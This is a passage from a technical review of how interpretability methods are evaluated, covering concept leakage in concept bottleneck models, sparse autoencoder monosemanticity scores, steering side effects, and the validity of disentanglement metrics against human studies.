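Leakage can occur even if the first part of the network is trained without the answers. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that soft values are a projection of the data onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the data's structure. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 discards most of this extra information. Parisini and colleagues regard a model as free of leakage by definition if it rounds the values and its two parts are trained separately.

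They distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, the extra information is about another concept. If the four cases in the table are equally common, the true concept 1 carries 0.31 bits about the answer, while the learned value carries 0.81. The learned value also carries 0.5 bits about concept 2, while the true concept 1 carries none.

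*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage differently, as only the information about the answer that the learned concepts add once all the true concepts are known. The example has no leakage by that definition, because the two true concepts already determine the answer.

### Two models with the same accuracy

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained two models on artificial data with three independent concepts. The task was to predict whether at least two of the concepts were present. The only difference between the models was that one restricted its concept values to between 0 and 1, while the other allowed any number. Their concept accuracies were almost identical, and both got nearly every answer right. But the unrestricted model's learned concepts were correlated with one another,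 even though the true concepts were independent. Concept accuracy could not show this because it only measures whether each value is on the correct side of a threshold.

The researchers also trained a similar pair of models on dSprites, with five yes-or-no concepts, and replaced randomly chosen concept values with the correct ones. These corrections improved the restricted model's answers but made the unrestricted model's much worse. An unrestricted value has no natural "correct" number, so the researchers used one near the top or bottom of its usual range. This choice probably didn't cause the decline, because when they compared two unrestricted models with second parts of different sizes, corrections harmed only the model with the smaller second part.

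High concept accuracy does not guarantee that a concept's value depends on the right part of the image either. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) used pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. In one version of the data, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but for most concepts the saliency maps did not highlight the right card. When the cards were dealt at random, the maps did highlight the right card. If cards always appear together, the network cannot learn from the labels which card is which.

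### Why disentanglement scores are a poor fit

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give four reasons for not using disentanglement scores on concept models:

- The scores expect one number per concept, but some models use several. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept by vectors, which according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* tends to amplify leakage.
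- Some scores need a program that can generate images with chosen concepts.
- The scores can miss information stored in small variations of a soft value.
- The scores treat any dependence between concepts as a fault.

The last objection is the most important because real concepts are often correlated. In CUB, the bird photo dataset used in most of this research, the ten attributes most informative about the species are highly correlated. A model that predicts them correctly has to reproduce those correlations.

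Suppose half of all birds have black wings, half have a black back, and the two attributes agree in 80% of birds. A perfect model has one dimension for each attribute, but its mutual information gap (MIG) is only 0.72, because the dimension for backs also carries 0.28 bits about wings. The disentanglement part of DCI (D) would still be about 1, because a probe can predict each attribute from its own dimension alone. The objection therefore holds for the MIG but is much weaker for D.

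### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a replacement that compares the learned concepts with the true ones instead of with an ideal in which concepts are independent. It uses the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

For every pair of concepts i and j, a small network predicts the true concept j from the learned concept i. The AUCs form a table A. A second table B contains the AUCs for the same predictions made from the true concept i. With k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

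OIS = (2/k) √(Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²).

It is 0 if the tables are identical and cannot exceed 1.

For the birds, knowing whether the wings are black predicts a black back with an AUC of 0.8. Here are the true values and some invented ones for a leaky model:

| Predicted from | Wings, true | Back, true | Wings, leaky model | Back, leaky model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept "black wings" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
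| Concept "black back" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The differences are −0.04, 0.14, 0.02 and −0.03. Their squares add up to 0.0225, whose square root is 0.15, so the OIS is also 0.15. Most of it comes from the learned "black wings", which predicts the back much better than real wings do. The perfect model, which the MIG penalised, has an OIS of 0.

The score also rises when information is missing. If both learned concepts were random noise, every AUC would be 0.5 and the OIS would be 0.82, even though no information would leak. And if two true concepts always occur together, like the hearts in the card pictures, a model could swap them and still have an OIS of 0.

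The niche impurity score (NIS) is designed to detect information spread over several dimensions. For each true concept, it removes every learned concept that correlates with the true one above a threshold, then measures how well a network can predict the true concept from the rest. The score is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 is meant to show that the remaining dimensions contain no information about the concept.

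Unlike the OIS, the NIS is calculated without comparing the model to the true concepts, so it also penalises correlation. In the bird example, wings and backs have a correlation of 0.6. For thresholds below 0.6, the procedure removes both dimensions, and the AUC is 0.5. Above 0.6, it leaves the other attribute's dimension, and the AUC is 0.8. The perfect model's NIS is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call both scores robust to correlation because the ranking of methods stayed the same when they correlated the concepts. The NIS can therefore be used to compare models on the same data, but its absolute value means little.

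### Testing the impurity scores

To check whether the scores detect leakage, the researchers made two sets of values for 3,000 artificial examples with five correlated concepts. In the pure set, a present concept got a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one got a value between 0 and 0.05. The impure set used the same ranges but divided each into 16 slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts. All five concepts could then be read from any single value, although rounding that value still gave the right result for its own concept. The scores below are out of 100, and lower is better for the first two.

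| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.69 | 22.58 |
| NIS | 66.25 | 72.36 |
| MIG | 99.93 | 99.93 |
| D | 99.99 | 99.50 |

The MIG probably did not detect the difference because its bins are too wide. With the usual 20 bins, each is 0.05 wide, so all 16 slots fall into the same bin. D hardly changed because the simplest way to predict each concept is still from its own dimension. The test shows that D can be nearly perfect even when leakage is severe, though no ordinary training method would produce such an elaborate code.

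A more realistic test used dSprites images in which the background colour matched the answer 75% of the time. On ordinary images, a model trained on this data predicted the concepts about as accurately as a normally trained one, but it got far more answers wrong. Its impurity scores were higher, which suggests that its concept values also encoded the background.

Concept labels did not guarantee purity. Concept whitening, which trains a network's activations to line up with labelled concepts, had an OIS at least as high as that of methods without concept labels.

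### Bottlenecks labelled by other models

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared four bottleneck models that learned their concepts from vision-language models with one trained on expert labels. The paper scored them on D, on a version of the OIS, and on LEAK, a score it introduced.

LEAK starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer. It trains one classifier on their true values and another on the model's values, and records how much better the second predicts the answer. It repeats this comparison as it adds the other concepts one at a time, then averages the differences, counting negative ones as zero. The table shows the results for CUB, where F1 measures how accurately the model predicts the species.

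| Model | F1 | LEAK | D | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Naïve | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

LF-CBM predicted species almost as well as the expert-labelled model, although its concepts were far more entangled. VLG-CBM came closest to the expert-labelled model in concept quality, probably because its labels for CUB were unusually good, with 97% precision and 90% recall.

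The expert-labelled model has the best D and OIS but the worst LEAK. A model with poor concepts can easily get a low LEAK, because its concepts rarely predict the answer better than the true ones do. On 3D Shapes, VLG-CBM had the lowest LEAK, but its answers were close to random. On photographs of celebrities, though, the expert-labelled model was best on all three scores.

The agreement between D and the OIS is weaker evidence than it looks. Debole and colleagues calculated the OIS from the same random forest importances that D uses, instead of from AUCs. A forest that predicts a true concept from all the true concepts will rely almost entirely on that concept. The comparison table therefore barely reflects the correlations between true concepts, which were the reason for inventing the OIS.

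### Training concepts to carry less

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tried to reduce leakage during training by penalising the information that the concepts retain about the image and rewarding the information they carry about the answer. This lowered both the OIS and the NIS for six kinds of concept model on CUB when all concepts were available. For IntCEM, a concept embedding model, the OIS fell from 8.7 to 6.2 and the NIS from 75.4 to 70.0 (out of 100), while accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.8%. The method also lowered both scores in most cases when the researchers removed half the concepts. In one exception, the OIS rose slightly and the NIS fell slightly, but both changes were within the margin of error.

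One of the larger improvements is doubtful. For the standard jointly trained model on CUB, the paper gives an OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43 and an NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31 before the penalty. All four numbers are identical to those Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published for their pure set of five artificial concepts. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the comparison needs repeating.

It is also unclear why the method works. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary bottleneck models sometimes retained less information about the image than versions trained with the penalty. A model with rounded concepts and separately trained parts, which should have no leakage, had an OIS of 3.8, about the same as some soft models. Much of the OIS may therefore reflect mistakes in predicting concepts rather than leakage.

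Parisini and colleagues report that their two measures predict how models respond to corrections much better than the OIS and NIS do. But these measures can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model called ECBM scored almost zero on both, because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concepts were free of leakage, but an explanation based on them would not describe how the model reached its answer.

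### Corrections and understanding

The OR example shows how leakage can make a correct edit harmful. Suppose concept 1 is absent and concept 2 is present, so the learned value for concept 1 is 0.30 and the model correctly answers "yes". If a user sees that concept 1 is absent and sets its value to 0, the model wrongly changes its answer to "no".

Before the edit, the same user might have noticed nothing wrong. The rounded concept values and the answer fit the rule "yes if either concept is present", so the user could correctly predict the model's output on new images. The user's mistaken belief is about what would happen if a concept changed, so in this case leakage would harm counterfactual simulation but not forward simulation.

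*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), by the first author of the paper on impurity scores, argues that some leakage is benign. It points out that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for CUB, such a model identified 48% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled dimensions identified 73%, and its accuracy also improved when concepts were corrected, because its training included examples with all the concepts set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage.

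Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that there is no conclusive evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable. This is a fair criticism of papers that never define interpretability. But the matching weights do not show that a person could follow the leaky model. Its 500 unlabelled dimensions could together outweigh the named concepts even if each has a small weight, and they must account for much of the extra accuracy. When these dimensions decide a prediction, an explanation that lists only the 22 concepts leaves out the reason for it.

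Corrections can also increase error in such models. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained similar models on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts and simulated correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91% of the sequences, the model's average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. The increases were small, and penalizing harmful steps during training reduced the share to 51%. Users are unlikely to check 50 concepts, so the error after the first few corrections matters more than the error after all 50.

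None of these experiments involved people. The largest relevant user studies, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 participants. People classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or birds as one of two species of sparrow, and some could see and change six concepts that a model had detected. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correct ones. They classified the birds correctly 88% of the time when they made at least one change and 79% when they made none. For emails, whose concepts were more subjective, changes brought no such benefit. About a third of those who could change concepts never did, so the people who did may simply have been more attentive.

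These models used yes-or-no concepts and separately trained parts, the design least prone to leakage. Bogani and colleagues did not vary the amount of leakage, and no published study appears to have done so with human participants. The evidence that leakage harms corrections therefore comes from simulations, and whether it harms people's understanding remains untested. A direct test could give people two models with the same accuracy but different amounts of leakage and ask them to predict each model's answer before and after a concept changes.

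## Sparse features and scores for single meanings

Concept bottleneck models have a list of concepts that someone wrote in advance. Large language models and image models have no such list, so researchers often look for concepts in them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal activity of the finished model.

### From internal activity to features

A single dimension of a large network often responds to several unrelated things. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe one that responds to both cellphones and rulers. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share dimensions.

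For example, a network might have only two dimensions for three concepts. It represents darkness as (1, 0), orange glow as (−0.5, 0.87) and streetlamps as (−0.5, −0.87). The first dimension responds to all three, but the three directions are 120° apart, so the concepts are easy to tell apart if only one is present. To detect them, we can multiply the representation by each direction number by number, add up the products, and set negative results to zero. For a dark picture without glow or lamps, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. If all three concepts are present, they cancel out and the representation is (0, 0), so superposition works only if few concepts occur together.

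A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. Given a representation h, it calculates

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c) and ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W, b and c are learned numbers. The direction dᵢ is what feature i adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest features. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a sparse one usually has more features than its input has dimensions. Pach and colleagues used up to 64 features per input dimension.

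The features have no names, and nobody has the table of true concepts that D, the MIG and the MCC require. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers could in principle infer a language model's true concepts, but only if the number of features were close to the number of concepts and people could check concepts at that level of detail. Both conditions are hard to verify. Zhang and Wang also cite a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features, so researchers can't simply treat one run's features as the true factors.

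### One meaning, several features

Researchers therefore often ask whether features are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one meaning. A monosemantic feature can still be entangled. For example, a feature that is active only for red cubes has one meaning, which anyone could name. But if half the objects are red, half are cubes and the two properties are independent, the feature carries 0.31 bits of information about colour and the same amount about shape, so it is completely entangled with respect to those two factors.

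A meaning can also be spread over many monosemantic features. Zhang and Wang describe a pattern they call feature sharding, in which several features add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but are active in different contexts. For example, a network might have two features for colour, each active in a different kind of sentence. An explanation would then name a different feature for each kind of sentence, and a reader might not realise that both stand for colour.

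Zhang and Wang give an example from a small language model, Pythia-160M. One feature was active on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times in the test text and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet when the researchers added either feature's direction to the model's activity, the word "aim" became more likely in most of the prompts. Someone who looked only at the words that activate these features would not guess that they have similar effects.

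### Comparing the inputs that activate a feature

One substitute for a disentanglement score measures how similar a feature's inputs are to one another. For images, Pach and colleagues use a separate image model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then calculate the similarity sₙₘ of every pair of pictures. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where aₙ is the feature's activity on picture n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and both sums run over all pairs of different pictures. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but a rarely active feature could not then reach the high scores it reports.)

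Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 on two pictures of pumpkins and 0.5 on a picture of a dog. If the pumpkin pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the dog picture, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with people's judgements. For each of 1,000 questions, three people from a pool of 71 saw the 16 pictures that most activated one feature beside the 16 that most activated another, and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority chose the feature with the higher score in 79% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 79% figure gives equal weight to small and large differences in score.

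People agreed with the scores much more often when the two scores were far apart. Agreement was 56% for differences below 0.1, about two thirds to 70% for differences between 0.1 and 0.3, and 81% for differences between 0.3 and 0.4. For the largest differences, the paper gives 93.5% in the text and 100% in a table. Small differences, where agreement was lower, are probably the most common in practice, because the scores of features from one sparse autoencoder typically had a standard deviation below 0.2.

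The score also seems to favour narrow concepts. Close-up pictures of koalas are alike in almost every way, while pictures of striped things may share only the stripes. Pach and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on pictures of plants and animals. Its features were arranged in five levels, which tended to run from general to specific, and the average score rose from 0.06 at the first level to 0.24 at the last. The question they asked people has the same bias, since koalas also look "more similar" than striped things. So agreement between people and the score doesn't show that low-scoring features are hard to understand.

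A clearer set of features may also account for less of what the model represents. When Pach and colleagues allowed about one active feature per picture, the average score was 0.37, and the features explained 31% of the variation in the model's activity. With about 50 active features, the average score fell to 0.07, but the features explained 75% of the variation.

The score's absolute value means little, because it depends on the image model used to compare pictures. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between two pictures was 0.52 with CLIP but 0.07 with another image model, DINOv3. Monosemanticity scores were correspondingly higher with CLIP. The choice of model mattered less when Pach and colleagues compared the score with people's judgments, since agreement was about the same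 with CLIP as with an earlier version of DINO.

Filus and Pokuciński propose comparing pictures by the sparse features they activate, which removes the need for a second image model. If one picture activates features A, B and C and another activates A, B and D, they share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. A feature's score is the average similarity of the pictures that activate it. With DINOv3 as the image model, the new score's correlation with the older one was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 sparse autoencoders. The researchers did not compare the new score with human judgements. It probably also favours narrow concepts. Red apples and red cars share few features other than redness, so a feature for "red" would get a low score.

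*FaCT* uses a consistency score that should reduce this problem by comparing only the relevant parts of pictures. For each picture, it averages an image model's representation over the pixels, giving more weight to those that contributed more to the concept. It then compares these averages across pictures, so a concept for helmets can score well even if the people wearing them are doing different things. It also subtracts the result for a random concept that highlights arbitrary regions, because pictures from the same class are alike anyway. Within a class, even random concepts had an average consistency of 0.40, compared with almost zero across all classes.

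The 38 people who rated the interpretability of FaCT's concepts also provided a check on this score. For concepts from a late layer, the score had a positive rank correlation with every participant's ratings. The correlation was above 0.4 for 33 people and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging, but each person rated at most about 23 displays of late-layer concepts, so the individual correlations are imprecise. The paper also acknowledges that the study was designed to compare explanation methods, not to test the score.

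### Testing a written description

For language models, the usual substitute is automated scoring, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023. As Zhang and Wang explain, a language model first reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words about the sea". A language model then receives only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. When the OpenAI researchers scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

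In a cheaper version, a language model only judges whether the feature is active in a passage as a whole. This reduced the estimated cost for 1.5 million features from about $200,000 to $1,300. The task is close to forward simulation of a single feature, with the language model in place of the person.

The choice of test passages can make a wrong description look right. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of words. A random sample of passages will probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates would then correctly predict that the feature is inactive in every passage, even though the description is incomplete. Descriptions that are too broad can also score well. In an example from earlier work, the description "stop" gets a high score for a feature that is active only on phrases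 such as "don't stop".

Zhang and Wang's main objection would apply even with perfect test passages. If a feature has five unrelated meanings and the description lists all five, the language model can predict the feature's activity as well as it could for a feature with one meaning. Automated scoring therefore measures whether someone can describe a feature, and a high score is not evidence that the feature is monosemantic. This argument seems right, and it needs no experiment. A reader might find the five-part description useful, since the passage would often show which meaning applied. But anyone who edited the feature to change one meaning would risk changing the other four.

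Their alternative score limits descriptions to one sentence of at most 15 words. The language model then ranks three passages in which the feature has high, medium and low activity. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The limit rules out long lists, but a description can still list five one-word meanings, so the new score only reduces the problem.

Zhang and Wang applied this test to features from more than 600 sparse autoencoders. The language model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activity, versus 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it suggests that an average over all features slightly overstates how clear the most active features are. An experiment with 128 artificial concepts, which did not rely on a language model's judgement, had a similar result. In 71 of 105 sparse autoencoders, the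 most active features were significantly less specific to one concept than the other features were.

### Four known concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues didn't need such substitutes because the four concepts in their generated sentences are known. Voice (active or passive) and tense (present or past) have two values each, sentiment has three (positive, neutral or negative), and subject area has four (news, science, fantasy or other). One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the models' internal activity.

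The features were well disentangled by the usual scores. D, informativeness and explicitness were all high, so most features were sensitive to only one concept and simple probes could recover every concept. But completeness was low. Even for such simple concepts, a probe generally needed about ten features before adding more made little difference.

The researchers also made positive sentiment and the science category occur together more often in the training data. Correlations of up to 0.5 barely changed the MCC of some methods, and the MCC of one kind of sparse autoencoder was stable even when the two always occurred together. Probes trained on labels had a higher MCC than the sparse autoencoders unless the correlation was very strong. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

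They then tested the features by steering, which means forcing a feature to a chosen value while the model runs and observing what changes. Earlier tests often looked only at the intended concept. For example, Pach and colleagues steered features in a model that describes pictures and found that its one-word answers became more similar to the pictures that activate the steered feature. This shows that steering had the intended effect, but not whether it changed anything else.

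For each value of a concept, such as "positive", Mueller and colleagues chose the feature most strongly correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest activity in training. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. Because D was high and completeness low, they expected that steering might fail to change the intended concept but would rarely change others.

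Instead, steering generally increased the intended concept but often changed several others as well. The researchers measured selectivity as the absolute change in the intended value divided by the sum of the absolute changes in all values of the other concepts. The table shows the average selectivity, with the highest in brackets, when sentiment and subject area were only weakly correlated in training.

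| Type of sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU: penalises total activity | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K: keeps the strongest features | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE: trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

These scores are easy to misread because selectivity has no upper limit and falls as researchers add more concepts to the test. For the "positive" feature, the sum covers two values for voice, two for tense and four for subject area. A selectivity of 0.29 means that these eight changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one, so each is about 0.4 times as large on average. Changes in voice and tense also count twice, since "active" becomes less likely when "passive" becomes more likely. The side effects were therefore usually smaller than the intended effect, but still too large to ignore.

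Mueller and colleagues also checked whether features interfered with one another. When they steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the features' separate effects (R² was at least 0.98), so interference can't explain the side effects. For example, if one feature adds 2 to "science" and 1 to "positive", and another adds 0.5 to "science" and 3 to "positive", steering both adds 2.5 to "science" and 4 to "positive", even though each feature affects both concepts.

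### Why a high score did not predict the effect of steering

D is calculated without intervening on the model. It depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The effect of steering depends on the feature's direction dᵢ, which belongs to the decoder, and on how later layers process the change. A feature can therefore be active only for science while steering along its direction also affects sentiment.

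A small invented example shows how this can happen even with perfect reconstruction. Let s be 1 for sentences about science and p be 1 for positive sentences, and let the representation be (s, p). A sparse autoencoder has three features:

- f₁ = s, with direction (1, 0.5)
- f₂ = p, with direction (0, 1)
- f₃ = s, with direction (0, −0.5).

They add up to (s, 0.5s + p − 0.5s) = (s, p), so the reconstruction is exact. Each feature depends on only one concept, so D is 1. But if someone raises f₁ from 1 to 5 and leaves the others alone, the representation changes by (4, 2). The sentence becomes more scientific and more positive, because f₃ no longer cancels the unwanted part of f₁'s direction.

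In this example, the side effect is possible because two features share the concept of science, which also keeps completeness below 1. The penalty on activity would favor merging two features as similar as f₁ and f₃ during training, but features that are only sometimes active together could compensate for each other in the same way. Whether this happened in the two language models is unknown.

As another possible explanation, Mueller and colleagues point to earlier research, which found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. They repeated the experiment with the features that had the strongest estimated effect on each concept. Steering these features caused larger changes, but selectivity was slightly lower overall, so choosing features by their effect did not solve the problem.

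The causal definition of disentanglement would not have ruled out these side effects either. It requires a dimension to stay the same when other factors in the input change. A dimension can meet this requirement, yet changing it directly, as steering does, can still change other concepts in the output.

The experiment covered only four categorical concepts, and setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may put a model into a state it never reaches by itself. Gentler steering could have smaller side effects. Even so, the results show that a high D does not establish what a feature does. Someone who reads that a "science" feature contributed strongly to an output might correctly predict when the feature will be active again, but wrongly assume that changing it would affect only the subject of the text.

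## Whether a score can stand in for a study with people

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from evidence such as correct answers, finished tasks or ratings. Social scientists call properties like this constructs, and other examples are intelligence and social status. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out that every formula for a construct rests on assumptions, and that people easily confuse the formula with the construct. D, the disentanglement part of DCI, is a formula for how a representation distributes factors over its dimensions. Using it to measure understanding adds further assumptions, which researchers have to test.

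Such tests are much rarer than new formulas. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 metrics for explanations in 362 sources, many of them minor variants of one another. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), researchers across AI evaluation have paid little attention to whether a measurement captures the property it is named after.

### Reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result when the property being measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was probably unreliable.

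If each observed score X is a true value T plus random error, reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the true values:

R = Var(T) / Var(X).

Random error also weakens correlations. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

Suppose a score is perfectly reliable but the human ratings have a reliability of only 0.5. Even if the score correlated perfectly with what the ratings are meant to measure, its correlation with the ratings themselves would be only about 0.71. A weak correlation can therefore result from noisy ratings rather than a wrong score.

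Disentanglement scores should be fairly repeatable if the representation, the probe and the software stay the same and there are enough images. Retraining a network with a new random seed often changes its score a lot, but this doesn't necessarily make the score unreliable, because each seed produces a different network and the scores may reflect real differences between them. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the training method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed.

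### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, and researchers have to support claims about it with several kinds of evidence.

A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. *A Sober Look* contains an indirect test of this. When training settings were chosen using one score and the resulting model was evaluated using a different score on the same data, the model did at least as well as a random one in 62% of trials, compared with 82% when the same score was used for both steps.

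Even perfect agreement between disentanglement scores would not be evidence about whether people understand a representation. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures gives "a false sense of security". Two formulas that use arrests to measure crime will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Similarly, D and the mutual information gap (MIG) both rely on a table of factors, so both can give a representation an excellent score even if the factors mean nothing to the user.

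A score has discriminant validity if it does not also track some other property. For example, a test for depression should not measure anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that there is no principled threshold for how much correlation is too much.

The slider experiments by Ross and colleagues show why this matters. Their three dSprites models differed in reconstruction error as well as in disentanglement:

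| dSprites model | D | Reconstruction error | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 8.1 | 0.51 |
| Ground truth | 1.00 | 8.9 | 0.75 |

The completion rate has a correlation of 0.94 with D and more than 0.99 with reconstruction error. On these figures alone, the explanation could be that the less accurate models gave people fewer images to search through. The results for the Sinelines curves count against that explanation, because the completion rate there had a correlation of 0.92 with D but almost none with reconstruction error (−0.07). With only three models per dataset, however, all of these correlations are weak evidence.

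A score has predictive validity if it predicts something else that should depend on what the score is meant to measure. Locatello and colleagues found that most disentanglement scores were somewhat correlated with how accurately a second program could predict the factors from the representation, but higher scores did not reliably mean that the program needed fewer examples. Neither result concerns people. The equivalent test for human understanding would be to use D to predict how well people will do with new models.

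### The circle

Kim and Mnih wanted a score because judging traversals by eye was too subjective. But researchers have often checked the scores by eye themselves. *A Sober Look*, for instance, presents two models that look about equally disentangled, although one has twice the other's MIG, and treats the gap as an artefact of the score. Tests on representations built from formulas, like those of Carbonneau and colleagues, avoid judgements by eye, but they compare a score with a definition rather than with people's understanding.

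The slider task was meant to supply the missing evidence from people, but Ross and colleagues also needed a way to check the task itself. They assumed that the ground-truth models were clearer than the autoencoders because they had chosen datasets with simple, known factors, and they cited D and the MIG in support. They then judged each task by whether it favoured the ground-truth models. The comparison task, which hid a single dimension, did not, and they rejected it partly for that reason.

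This makes it circular to use the slider results as proof that people understand disentangled models better. If people had done worse with the disentangled models, the researchers could have blamed the task, as they did with the comparison task, instead of questioning the premise.

Ross and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that checking any measuring method generally requires a precisely known quantity. Their assumption that the ground-truth models are clearer also has some independent support from the pilot study, where one student worked out all five dSprites sliders during the first question but could not tell what the autoencoder's sliders did. Anyone who accepts this assumption has good reason to think the slider task can detect a large difference in clarity.

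The same reasoning doesn't extend to small differences, just as a thermometer that can distinguish ice from boiling water might still be too inaccurate to detect a fever.

### Plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applies a different standard: whether a simplified task predicts what happens in the real one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

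In the simplified task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people decided for themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Each of those 65 saw both kinds of explanation, as did everyone in the simplified task.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
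| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Preferences reversed between the two tasks. The simplified task showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations, but people making real decisions caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. They nevertheless preferred the ingredients, so asking them which explanation was better would also have given the wrong answer.

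Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal without it. When 11 more people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. This is a problem for Ross and colleagues, because their best evidence that the slider task measures understanding comes from students who were thinking aloud.

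Ross and colleagues knew of this study (Elena Glassman co-wrote both papers) and made the sliders part of the task so that participants couldn't ignore them. A radiologist with a long queue of x-rays may still skip the explanation. Ross and colleagues also object to using performance on a real task as the standard, because it has no fixed relationship to understanding. A laboratory version of a real task is also a substitute, so the comparison only shows "whether one proxy predicts another".

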